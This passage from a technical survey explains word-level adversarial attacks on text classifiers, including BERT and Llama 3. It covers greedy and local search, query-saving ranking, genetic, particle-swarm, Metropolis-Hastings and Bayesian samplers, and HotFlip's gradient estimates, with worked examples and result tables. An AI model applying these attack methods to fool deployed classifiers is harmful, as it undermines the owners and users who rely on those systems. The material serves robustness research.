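If *f* is submodular and never negative, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. Adding the *m* words of the best possible set to the current set, one after another, would close the whole gap to the best value, so on average each word would close 1/*m* of it. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of these words would close that much if the attacker added it now, and greedy search picks a word that is at least as good. Each round therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*m* of the gap. After *m* rounds, at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%.

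A text that scores at least 63% of the best possible score may still not flip the label. Suppose a model has two classes and the best allowed text gives the wrong class a probability of 75%. The bound then guarantees a probability of only 47%, which is too low to change the label.

Computing *f*(*S*) exactly also takes more work than ordinary greedy search, because the attacker has to try the candidates for all the words in *S* in combination instead of fixing each replacement and moving on. Lei and colleagues' own attack falls between the two. It uses the gradient to choose up to five words at a time, then tries their candidates together. On Yelp reviews, with at most 20% of the words replaced, it succeeded against a convolutional network in 55.9% of cases, compared with 45.0% for ordinary greedy search over the same candidates. Some of that gain may come from how the words are chosen rather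 than from trying their candidates together.

In case A the scores add, so returns never increase and greedy search finds the best text. In case B, "decent" lowers the score by 0.3 in the original text (from 1.6 to 1.3), but by 1.4 once "good" is in the text (from 1.3 to −0.1). Lei and colleagues' function behaves the same way. Allowing only "fine" to change gains 0.7, but allowing it to change when "great" already may gains a further 0.9. Because the gain grows, *f* is not submodular and the 63% bound doesn't apply.

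Lei and colleagues prove submodularity, which would make a classifier behave like case A, for two kinds of heavily simplified network. One is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a hidden state from each word to the next, here reduced to a single number. The weights on that number must be positive, and the function applied at each step must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it flattens out as its input grows. This excludes the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and allows S-shaped functions such as tanh only where their input is positive. The recurrent network in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 hidden units.

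The other proof concerns a convolutional network, in which each filter passes over short windows of text and outputs its highest response. Lei and colleagues require that the windows don't overlap, that the output weights aren't negative, that the network has no final step turning scores into probabilities, and that no replacement lowers any filter's response. These conditions still look too weak when a window holds several words. Suppose a filter's response is 10 for one window and 0 for another, and the second window contains two words whose replacements add 6 each. Either replacement alone leaves the maximum at 10, but both together raise it to 12. Returns therefore increase, because the second replacement adds 2 after the first but would add nothing on its own.

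*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* gives a counterexample showing that the function for BERT is not submodular in general. On one IMDB review, inserting "get" raised the probability of the wrong class by 2.92 millionths. After "cinema" had replaced another word, the same change raised it by 4.77 millionths. But such small changes provide little evidence about how often interactions are strong enough to mislead a greedy search.

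The same paper proposes a *local search* that can undo its choices. In each round, the attacker may replace another word, restore an original word, or exchange a candidate for a different one, and makes whichever change helps most. In case B, this search first picks "grand" and then "decent", as greedy search does. In the third round it also considers exchanging "grand" for "good", which brings the score to −0.1. If the attacker reuses earlier answers, that takes thirteen queries.

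Local search stops when no single change improves the text. If *f* is submodular, the final text reaches at least a third of the best possible value, or at least half if some word has more than two candidates. These fractions are lower than 63%, but the proof also covers functions that are not submodular. It adds a correction for how far the function is from being submodular. With strong interactions, this correction can be so large that the bound is useless.

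### Making the ranking cheaper

Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the attacker replaces anything. TextFooler uses 1,134 queries per IMDB review, about 215 of them for ranking, so getting the same ranking without any queries would cut the total by less than a fifth. The reduction would be greater in an attack that tries fewer candidates per word, because ranking would take up a larger share of its queries.

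In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) also doubted the ranking itself. Deleting a word changes the meaning of the text, so when the model's confidence falls, the attacker can't tell whether the cause is the loss of that word or the damage to the sentence. They combined two other signals instead.

A separate model with an attention mechanism, a component that assigns each word a weight for its part in the decision, can score all the words in one pass without querying the target. Maheshwary and colleagues trained such a model on different data from the target's, using Yelp reviews for attacks on IMDB classifiers and IMDB reviews for attacks on Yelp classifiers.

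The other signal comes from the candidates. The attacker puts each candidate for a word into the text in turn, converts each resulting text into a vector with a sentence encoder, and groups the vectors by *locality-sensitive hashing*, which tends to put similar vectors together. The method draws five random directions and gives each vector a code of five ones and zeros, which records whether it points along or against each direction. Texts with the same code form a group. The attacker queries one random text per group and takes the largest drop in confidence as the word's score. Ten near-identical candidates may then need one or two queries instead of ten. Because an unlucky draw can split similar texts, Maheshwary and colleagues repeat the hashing fifteen times and use the draw with the fewest groups. They multiply each word's score by its attention weight, rank the words by the product,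 and replace them much as TextFooler does.

Against BERT on IMDB, this method used 563 queries and succeeded in 96.4% of cases, while PWWS, with the same candidates, used 1,584 and succeeded in 97.5%. In TextFooler's candidate space, it used 750 queries and succeeded in 98.4% of cases, while TextFooler used 1,130 and succeeded in 98.8%. The reduction of 380 queries is more than TextFooler uses for ranking, so part of it must come from trying candidates for fewer words. Maheshwary and colleagues report an average reduction of 75%, but that figure includes comparisons with two sampling methods that use far more queries. Across their datasets and targets, the reduction was 62% to 74% against PWWS and 12% to 39% against TextFooler, and it was smallest where the texts were short.

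They also tried random order, but without holding the share of replaced words fixed as Jin and colleagues had. On IMDB, random order still succeeded in 90.5% of cases and took 508 queries, fewer than the full method, but it replaced 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. The two experiments suggest that a good ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attacker has to change, and that it becomes essential to success when a constraint caps that number.

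#### Searching by halves

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, look for the most influential word by repeatedly splitting the text in half. The attacker queries the model twice, each time with a different half removed. The half whose removal causes the larger drop in the model's score is split again in the same way, until one word is left. This takes about 2·log₂(*n*) queries for a text of *n* words, or 16 for 256 words. The attacker stores every score in a tree and, if another word is needed, resumes from the most promising unexplored part.

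The savings disappear if the attacker has to explore the whole text, because it then has to score the halves, quarters and so on as well as the single words. That takes almost 2*n* queries, compared with *n* for deleting each word once. Splitting also saves little on short texts. In the six-word example, it takes six queries to find "great", as many as deleting each word once.

Splitting can also lead to the wrong word. Removing a half with three words worth 0.4 each has a larger effect than removing a half with one word worth 1.0, so the search moves away from the strongest word. In Ghosh and Rusert's tests, the top ten words found by splitting missed the word that ranking by deletion put first in 255 of 1,000 AG News texts and 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ten random words missed it in 647 and 921, respectively. They see "ample overlap" between the two rankings, but that description is generous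 given that splitting missed the top word in more than half of the IMDB reviews.

Ghosh and Rusert then ran complete attacks with WordNet synonyms, replacing at most 15 words. The success rates below follow from the accuracies they report for BERT:

| Dataset | Queries, deletion | Queries, BinarySelect | Success, deletion | Success, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 53% | 47% |
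| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 44% | 28% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 37% | 35% |

The results for the other four targets, three of them relatives of BERT, are similar, with large savings and clear losses of effectiveness on the long reviews and little difference on the news items. Ghosh and Rusert put the loss of effectiveness for one of them, ALBERT, at 23% on IMDB. That figure matches the relative difference in the model's accuracy after the two attacks, but the success rate fell by a third, from 47% to about 32%.

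Without a limit on replaced words, BinarySelect's loss of success almost disappeared, but so did its reduction in queries. On IMDB, an attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took 526 queries with BinarySelect and 407 with deletion. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew beforehand how many replacements each review needed could choose the better method every time and need only 341 queries. They tried to predict the number of replacements from the model's confidence in the original text, but the resulting attack took 419 queries at best, slightly more than deletion.

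#### Combining splitting with deletion

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert try to combine the strengths of both approaches in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (September 2025). Their *Hybrid Select* splits the text into *N* parts instead of two, continues with the most influential part, and switches to deleting single words once a part is shorter than a tenth of the text. A variant makes the first split at sentence boundaries. *Dynamic Select* sorts a sample of texts into five groups by length, finds which *N* needs the fewest queries in each group, and uses that *N* for new texts of similar length.

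They tested these methods with WordNet synonyms and no limit on how many words could be replaced. The targets were DistilBERT, DeBERTa and four text-generating language models, the most recent being Llama 3 from 2024. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on IMDB, with the success rate in brackets. The last column shows the sentence-level variant with later splits into three parts.

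| Target model | Deletion | BinarySelect | Hybrid Select, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 (99%) | 484 (98%) | 362 (98%) |
| DeBERTa | 303 (70%) | 372 (71%) | 302 (71%) |
| GPT-2 | 593 (90%) | 652 (90%) | 443 (98%) |
| GPT-Neo | 462 (98%) | 583 (98%) | 445 (98%) |
| T5 | 412 (99%) | 480 (98%) | 368 (98%) |
| Llama 3 | 430 (98%) | 547 (98%) | 454 (97%) |

Belde and colleagues report that Hybrid Select needs about 25% fewer queries than BinarySelect (362 instead of 484), but BinarySelect was worse than plain deletion on all six models. Compared with deletion, Hybrid Select saves 15% of queries on DistilBERT, 25% on GPT-2 and almost none on DeBERTa, and it needs 6% more on Llama 3. On five of the six models, the sentence-level attack also replaced more words than deletion did, for instance 10% instead of 7% on Llama 3.

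Dynamic Select alone used more queries than deletion on five of the six models. Combined with Hybrid Select, it used the fewest queries of these methods on Llama 3, at 415, but its success rate fell to 69% on GPT-2 and 73% on GPT-Neo.

Belde and colleagues tested the word-level version of Hybrid Select with three parts on five models. On short film reviews of about 20 words, it used 17% to 25% fewer queries than deletion on all five, with a success rate at most two percentage points lower. On Yelp reviews, which average 157 words, it used more queries than deletion on four models out of five. They had expected the largest gains on long texts, where deletion has the most words to go through.

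## How does random sampling find replacements?

Greedy search fails in case B of the six-word example because it settles on "grand" in the first round. An attacker who sends the 26 changed texts in random order, without repeating any, settles on nothing and is certain to reach one of the three texts that flip the label. If *K* of the *N* texts flip it, they divide the other *N* − *K* into *K* + 1 gaps of equal expected length, and the attacker has to get through the first gap before the first success. The expected number of queries is therefore

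(*N* − *K*)/(*K* + 1) + 1 = (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1),

which is 27/4 = 6.75 in case B and 27/2 = 13.5 in case A. Greedy search takes 12 queries in case A, so on a text this small blind drawing costs only slightly more, and it needs nothing beyond the label.

A longer text of 20 words, with three candidates per word, has about a trillion changed versions, and greedy search with ranking sends at most 80 of them to the model. Random sampling needs as few queries only if roughly one version in 80 flips the label. Most draws would also be unusable under a 25% cap on replaced words, because a uniform draw replaces each word with a probability of 3/4 and so changes about 15 of the 20.

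Practical samplers start close to the original text and use the scores from earlier queries to choose where to sample next. Label-only samplers, such as LBA and the genetic search in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), receive only the predicted label, so they need something other than scores to guide the search.

### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, borrowed the idea of natural selection. Their attacker has score access and aims for a particular wrong class, and the *fitness* of a text is the probability that the target model gives to that class. The search runs as follows:

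1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and skipping articles and prepositions. Take its eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance and keep the four that a language model finds most plausible in that place. Query the target with each of the four and keep the fittest text. This step is the *mutation*.
2. Mutate the original text 60 times to get a *population* of 60 changed texts.
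3. If the fittest text in the population has the wanted label, return it.
4. Otherwise copy the fittest text into the next generation unchanged. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, and build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other at random. This is the *crossover*.
5. Mutate every child and go back to step 3, for at most 20 generations.

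In case B, the first mutations can only produce "grand", "okay" or "picture", since each is the best candidate for its word. If a later mutation changes "fine" in the text with "grand", it picks "decent", which leads to the same dead end as greedy search. Crossover can escape this dead end because it can bring back an original word, which greedy search never does. If the parents are "A grand film with decent acting" and "A great picture with fine acting", one child in four takes "decent" from the first and "great" from the second. If the next mutation of that child changes "great", the attacker tries "good" with "decent", and the label flips.

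Yoo and colleagues give the number of queries as *gpT* for *g* generations, a population of *p* and *T* candidates per word. The settings above give 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800 queries. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, because each mutation tries candidates for only one random word. A long text may still need more generations than the limit allows.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on two small networks. The first was a recurrent network that classified IMDB reviews, which they limited to 100 words. The second classified SNLI sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence.

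The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average, under a cap of 20%. It succeeded on 70% of the sentence pairs under a cap of 25%, which allows only two changes in a nine-word sentence.

To check that the population mattered, Alzantot and colleagues also applied the mutation step greedily to a single text. This greedy version succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Some of the gap between it and the full algorithm must come from the number of queries. The greedy version takes about 80 queries to change 20 words of a 100-word review one after another, while the full algorithm may use up to 4,800.

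Alzantot and colleagues also showed 100 of the changed reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. This is well above the rates Guo and colleagues found for more recent attacks on short reviews. The volunteers also rated how different each review was from its original, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

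Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 reviews changed by the search to the model's training data. The model then classified nearly all of those reviews correctly, but it was as easy to attack on new reviews as before.

### Particle swarm optimisation

A genetic algorithm combines texts from the current generation and keeps no earlier ones. *Particle swarm optimisation* also keeps the best texts found so far and moves the population towards them. It was first developed for continuous spaces, where each point in the swarm, called a particle, has a position and a velocity. Zang and colleagues adapted it to words. A particle's position is a changed text, its score is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class the attacker wants, and its velocity has one number per word, which determines how likely that word is to change.

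The attacker creates 60 particles by replacing one random word of the original in each, and gives every word a random starting velocity between −1 and 1. Each round then has four steps:

1. Query the target with every particle. Stop if one has the wanted label. Otherwise record the best text that each particle has reached so far (its own best) and the best that any particle has reached (the swarm's best).
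2. Update the velocity of each word.
3. Decide at random whether the particle moves towards its own best text. If it does, each word changes to the one in that text with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*v*), where *v* is the word's velocity. Then do the same for the swarm's best text.
4. Mutate the particle with probability max(0, 1 − 2*r*), where *r* is the share of words that already differ from the original. A particle with a quarter of its words changed mutates half the time, and one with half its words changed never does.

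Over the rounds, a particle's chance of moving towards its own best text falls from 80% to 20%, while its chance of moving towards the swarm's best text rises from 20% to 80%, so the particles spread out at first and gather in later rounds.

Zang and colleagues give this formula for the velocity of a word *x*, where *a* is the word in the same place in the particle's own best text and *b* the word there in the swarm's best:

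*v* ← *ωv* + (1 − *ω*)[*I*(*a*, *x*) + *I*(*b*, *x*)].

*I* is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ, and the weight *ω* on the old velocity falls from 0.8 to 0.2. As printed, the formula works against the pull towards the best texts. With *ω* = 0.5 and an old velocity of 0, a word that differs from both best texts gets a velocity of −1 and a 27% probability of changing, while a word that already matches both gets a velocity of +1 and a 73% probability, although copying it would change nothing. Swapping the two values of *I* reverses these probabilities and gives the behaviour that Zang and colleagues describe, so the signs are probably an error in the paper.

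Yoo and colleagues give the maximum number of queries for particle swarm search on a text of *W* words as *gpWT*, which is *W* times that of the genetic algorithm. In the version they describe, a mutation generates every text that differs from the particle by one replacement and then samples one of them. With 60 particles, 20 rounds and three candidates per word, the maximum is 72,000 queries for a 20-word text and 720,000 for a 200-word text, compared with 3,600 for the genetic algorithm in both cases. Zang and colleagues describe the mutation as a plain random replacement, which would need far fewer queries.

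Zang and colleagues attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. They used texts of 10 to 100 words and kept to their 25% cap. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when all three searches used WordNet synonyms.

| Search | BERT: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI | BiLSTM: IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 |
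| Genetic algorithm | 92.9 | 78.4 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 51.4 |
| Particle swarm | 96.2 | 80.9 | 62.6 | 98.7 | 79.2 | 61.8 |

They ran the same comparison with embeddings and with HowNet, but the particle swarm's results with one of these two word lists are identical to the genetic algorithm's results with the other in all six columns. At least one of those rows presumably contains a copying error, so the WordNet figures are safer to rely on.

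The swarm was ahead in every comparison, and its lead over the genetic algorithm was largest with few rounds or a small population. Zang and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, but they matched the number of rounds and the population size, not the number of queries. By Yoo and colleagues' count, a round of the swarm uses many times more queries than a round of the genetic algorithm. A later section covers Yoo and colleagues' own controlled comparison of the two methods.

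Retraining on the swarm's output made the attack slightly less successful. When Zang and colleagues added 692 changed texts, a tenth of the size of the SST-2 training set, to the BiLSTM's training data, the success rate of the same attack fell from 93.8% to 90.9%. It fell to 89.5% when they instead added 692 hand-picked texts whose correct label had not changed. Later attackers used the word-level swarm to search other kinds of candidates. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses it to search among words linked to the original by chains of association.

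### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Population methods favour the better texts at every step. *Metropolis-Hastings sampling*, a method from 1950s physics, follows a single text and sometimes moves to a worse one on purpose. It draws items from a probability distribution over a set too large to list. The attacker chooses two things:

- The *target distribution* π(*x*), which has nothing to do with the target model, gives each text a weight. The better a text suits the attacker, the larger its weight.
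- The *proposal* *q*(*x*′|*x*) is the probability of suggesting the text *x*′ when the current text is *x*.

The attacker draws a suggestion from the proposal and moves to it with probability

α = min{1, π(*x*′)*q*(*x*|*x*′) / (π(*x*)*q*(*x*′|*x*))}.

If the sampler rejects a proposed replacement, the current text stays. Under mild conditions, a long enough run visits each text in proportion to its weight. The acceptance formula uses only the ratio of two weights, so the attacker never has to add up the weights of all texts.

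One step in case B shows the arithmetic. Let the weight of a text be the probability of "negative", and suppose that the model turns a sum *s* into this probability by 1/(1 + *e*^*s*). "A grand film with fine acting" has a sum of 0.8 and a weight of 0.310. The proposal suggests exchanging "grand" for "good", which gives a sum of 1.3 and a weight of 0.214. If the reverse suggestion is equally likely, the two values of *q* cancel and

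α = 0.214 / 0.310 = 0.69.

The attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and replaces "grand" with "good" if the number is below the acceptance probability α, which is 0.69 here. Greedy search would never make this replacement, but replacing "good" with "decent" then flips the label. If the proposal distribution suggested "good" from "grand" twice as often as "grand" from "good", α would fall to 0.35. This correction keeps the attacker from visiting a text more often merely because it is suggested often.

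#### Fluent texts, and a dispute about meaning

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used the method to obtain texts that read well. Their target distribution is

π(*x*) ∝ LM(*x*) · *C*(*ỹ*|*x*),

where LM(*x*) is the probability that a language model gives to the text and *C*(*ỹ*|*x*) is the probability that the target model gives to a wrong class *ỹ*. A text with a large weight is both fluent and close to misclassification.

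Their attacker goes through the words in order and proposes to replace the current word, insert a word beside it or delete it. For a replacement, two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, select the 30 words that fit best between the words on either side. The attacker queries the target with each and draws one with a probability proportional to π. A run has at most 200 proposals, or 200 × 30 = 6,000 queries, and ends as soon as the label flips. The guarantee about long runs has little bearing on such an attack, because the attacker wants one successful text soon rather than a faithful sample.

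The acceptance step for replacements also does less than the formula suggests. With score access, the probabilities of the proposal and its reverse are both proportional to π over the same list of 30 words. If the old word is on the list, everything in the ratio cancels and α is 1. If it isn't, the reverse probability is zero and the attacker always rejects the replacement. The attacker accepted 17.9% of proposals on IMDB and 9.7% on SNLI, so either the old word was often missing from the list or the attacker seldom accepted insertions and deletions.

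The full-access version drops insertions and deletions and uses the gradient to choose the shortlist of 30 words. It multiplies each word's language-model score by the cosine similarity between the direction the gradient favours in the embedding space and the direction the replacement would move the text. It then draws at random from the shortlist, which makes it a hybrid of gradient-based and sampling-based search.

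Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with the genetic algorithm on recurrent networks:

| Search | IMDB: success | Queries | SNLI: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 98.7% | 1,428 | 76.8% | 972 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, score access | 98.7% | 1,372 | 86.6% | 682 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, full access | 99.9% | 748 | 88.6% | 525 |

The sampled texts were also more fluent as measured by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, especially on SNLI. Volunteers who ranked 20 SNLI examples from 1 (most fluent) to 3 agreed only in part, giving the score-access version an average rank of 1.80, the genetic algorithm 1.93 and the full-access version 2.03.

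Yoo and colleagues single out this comparison as a severe case of unequal search spaces, because Alzantot and colleagues restricted candidates to words of similar meaning and Zhang and colleagues did not. In an example from the paper, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second says that a male has a device near his mouth. The full-access attack changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his home". The model's answer changed from "implied" to "neither", which is correct for the new sentence. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the results and left the method out of their comparison.

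Zhang and colleagues conceded the point about meaning in their paper. They called limits on similarity essential for tasks such as SNLI and suggested limiting embedding distance. For IMDB, they protected meaning to some extent by barring changes to sentiment words such as "great" and negations such as "not". Three volunteers judged 40 changed reviews from each method, and 97% to 99% counted as real adversarial examples.

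The criticism therefore matters most for SNLI, where the score-access sampler had its clearest lead. On IMDB, the sampler used only 4% fewer queries, and the large reduction came from the gradient. The failed replication is the more serious problem because it puts all of these figures in doubt.

#### Sampling how much to change

Two later attacks include similarity of meaning in the weights. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) again proposes insertions, deletions and replacements, and chooses the position at random, favoring words whose deletion lowers the model's confidence. The weight of a text is the probability of a wrong answer plus the text's similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. Once that probability is high enough to guarantee a misclassification, raising it further doesn't increase the weight, so from then on the sampler improves only similarity.

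On AG News, the attack succeeded against a relative of BERT in 81.9% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the same proposals without the acceptance step. Ni and colleagues count only texts that keep a minimum similarity and have less than 25% of their words changed, and a walk that accepts every proposal easily breaks these limits. The acceptance step therefore seems much more valuable here than in the earlier attack. Inserting and deleting words contributed less. Against a smaller network on the same dataset, the full attack succeeded in 93.1% of cases and replacements alone in 87.0%.

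*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) samples both the replacements and the number of changed words. Each proposal either changes one more word or restores one. The attack measures each word's importance by deleting it. Let *l*₁ be the total importance of the words already changed, and *l*₂ that of the others. The probability of proposing a restoration is *e*^*l*₁/(*e*^*l*₁ + *e*^*l*₂). In the six-word example, with only "great" changed, *l*₁ is 1.0 and *l*₂ is 0.6, so the attacker proposes to restore "great" 60% of the time. A second sampler then tries restoring several words at once and redrawing the remaining replacements.

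Candidates must appear both among a masked language model's guesses and in HowNet. Against the smaller network on AG News, requiring both raised the success rate to 93.8%, from 90.1% with the language model's guesses alone and 85.1% with HowNet alone. The increase is surprising because the rule only removes candidates. It suggests that a sampler with a fixed number of draws otherwise uses many of them on words that would lower the similarity score too much. Against BERT on short film reviews, the results stopped improving after about 100 of the 1,000 rounds that Ni and colleagues allowed.

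### Bayesian optimisation

All of these samplers discard most of their query results. The genetic algorithm may query thousands of texts, but only the current population influences the next draw. In *Bayesian optimisation*, the attacker fits a small statistical model to the past queries for a text and uses it to choose the next one, so chance plays only a minor part. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) brought the method from attacks on image and graph classifiers to text in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data via Bayesian Optimization*.

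The attacker tries to raise the margin, which is the target's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. The label flips once the margin reaches zero. The fitted model is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the margin of each untried text as a bell curve. The curve's mean is close to the margins of similar texts already tried, and its spread is wide where the attacker has tried nothing similar.

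Lee and colleagues define the similarity of two texts as a product with one factor per word position. The factor is 1 where the texts have the same word and *e*^(−1/β) where they differ, and each position has its own β. With β = 5, a difference at that position multiplies the similarity by 0.82, so the two texts should still score alike. With β = 0.5, the factor is 0.14, and one text's score is little help in predicting the other's. The attacker fits the β values to the queries made so far. A small β marks an important word, so the attack learns a ranking of word importance that it can update during the search, while TextFooler fixes its ranking at the start.

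To choose the next text to query, the attacker computes each candidate's *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the best margin so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best margin is −0.60. Text A has a predicted margin of −0.55 with no uncertainty, so its expected improvement is 0.05. Text B has a lower predicted margin, −0.65, but a standard deviation of 0.20, so its expected improvement is 0.057. The attacker queries B first because its margin could be much higher than predicted.

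Plain Bayesian optimisation copes badly with long texts. The number of queries needed to cover the space rises exponentially with the number of words, and the time to fit the model rises with the cube of the number of past queries. Lee and colleagues keep both down in several ways:

- They split the text into blocks of neighbouring words and optimise one block at a time, starting with the most important.
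- They fit the model to a subset of the past queries for that block, chosen to be as different from one another as possible.
- They look only at texts that differ from the best one so far by a single word, and query them in batches of dissimilar texts.

Once the label has flipped, a second search looks for a nearby text that still flips it with fewer changed words.

Lee and colleagues compared their attack with three older searches, each time using the older search's own candidates and query budget. These are the success rates and average queries against BERT:

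| Dataset and candidates | Older search | Its result | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, WordNet | PWWS | 57.1%, 367 queries | 77.4%, 217 queries |
| AG News, embeddings | TextFooler | 84.7%, 346 | 96.0%, 154 |
| AG News, HowNet | Particle swarm | 67.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 5,176 |
| IMDB, WordNet | PWWS | 97.6%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 449 |
| IMDB, embeddings | TextFooler | 99.1%, 712 | 99.6%, 339 |
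| IMDB, HowNet | Particle swarm | 100%, 113,343 | 100%, 352 |

The particle swarm uses many queries in practice. Bayesian optimisation reached at least the same success rate with 8% of the swarm's queries on AG News and 0.3% on IMDB. The swarm averaged 5,176 queries on AG News, probably because the average includes failed attacks. Almost three in ten attacks failed on that dataset, and each failure could use up a large query budget.

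The attack used 41% to 73% fewer queries than the ranked searches. The saving was smaller against the method of Maheshwary and colleagues, which groups similar candidates by hashing. On IMDB, the attack used a third to nearly half fewer queries than that method and succeeded slightly more often.

The attack uses many of its remaining queries on a second search that makes the result less conspicuous. On short film reviews with WordNet synonyms, the full attack used 94 queries, compared with 143 for PWWS. Without the second search, the attack needed only 25. An attacker limited to very few queries could therefore stop at the first success and accept a few more changed words.

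Both attacks chose from the same candidates, so these gains must come from the search. However, Lee and colleagues didn't test their attack against beam search or the local search that can undo its choices. Those are closer rivals, because the attack's main advantage is that it can revise earlier replacements. Fitting the model also takes computing time that a query count leaves out. On Yelp reviews, the attack still found successful texts sooner than PWWS, but the target was the large version of XLNet, a relative of BERT, which is slow to run. With a small, fast target, choosing each query could take more time than sending fewer queries saves.

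## How does a gradient point to a replacement?

An attacker with full access to the target model can estimate the effect of every possible replacement before sending it any changed text. The estimate comes from the model's *loss*, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Developers train a model by computing how the loss depends on the weights and changing the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on the text, and changes the text to raise the loss.

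### HotFlip's estimate

To use a gradient, the attacker has to describe a change of words as a change of numbers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave each position in the text a list of switches, one for each word in the vocabulary. The switch of the word that stands there is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing word *a* with word *b* at position *i* then means turning one switch off and another on. If the loss were a straight-line function of the switches, it would change by exactly

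∂*L*/∂*x*_*ib* − ∂*L*/∂*x*_*ia*,

where *x*_*ib* is the switch for word *b* at position *i*. A network first turns the switches into an embedding by adding up the vectors of all words, each multiplied by its switch. By the chain rule, the derivative for a switch is therefore its word's embedding multiplied by the gradient ∇_*i* *L* at that position, and the estimate becomes

change in loss ≈ (*e*_*b* − *e*_*a*) · ∇_*i* *L*.

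The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The estimate is large when the move from *a* to *b* is long and points in the direction that raises the loss.

One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives its gradient at every position. Scoring a replacement then takes only a dot product, without running the model again. For a text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, these two passes are enough to score about 600,000 replacements, which would otherwise each need a separate query.

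In the six-word example, let the loss be the negative of the review's sum. The estimates are then 0.3 for "good", 0.8 for "grand", 0 for "movie", 0.2 for "picture", 0.3 for "decent" and 0.7 for "okay". They are exact in case A because the scores add. Together, the best candidates for the three words would lower the sum by 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.7, just enough to bring it from 1.6 to −0.1. The attacker makes all three replacements at once and needs one query to confirm that the label flips. Greedy search took twelve queries for the same text, and ranked search took nine.

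A real loss is curved, so the estimate is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the model turns a sum *s* into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*) for "positive", and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. At a sum of 1.6, the estimate for "grand" is 0.13, while the true rise in the loss is 0.19. This error is harmless because it shrinks all six estimates by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Curvature inside the network is a bigger problem because it can affect some replacements much more than others.

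#### Why the estimates don't always add up

In case B, the penalty for "good" with "decent" is −1.1 times the switches for both words. Its derivative with respect to the switch for "good" is −1.1 times the switch for "decent". That switch is 0 in the original review, so the derivative is also 0. The same holds for the other pair, so the gradient is the same as in case A. An attacker who adds up the single estimates again expects −0.1 for "A grand picture with okay acting", but the true score is 0.4 and the attack fails.

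HotFlip avoids some of these errors by computing a new gradient after every change. To score a sequence of changes, the attacker adds up their estimated gains, each computed from the text being changed, and a beam search keeps the best sequences. With a beam of width 3 in case B, the attacker keeps one text with "grand", one with "okay" and one with either of the two words tied at 0.3, say "good". The gradient for the text with "good" now includes the penalty, because that switch is on, and gives an estimated gain of 1.4 for "decent". The attack runs the model five times: once on the original, three times on the texts in the beam and once to confirm that the label flips. Beam search with score access took up to sixteen queries.

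A search with beam width *b* and up to *r* changes takes about *br* forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Testing every change in a text of length *L* with a vocabulary of size *V* would take about *brLV* forward passes. A narrow beam can still miss the right pair. With a width of 1, HotFlip chooses "grand" in case B, as greedy search does.

#### From characters to words

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that process text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed their classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. The attack could also insert or delete a character, which shifts the rest of the word by one place, so it treated each insertion or deletion as a series of replacements. With a beam of width 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, it fooled the classifier on more than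 90% of news items, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence.

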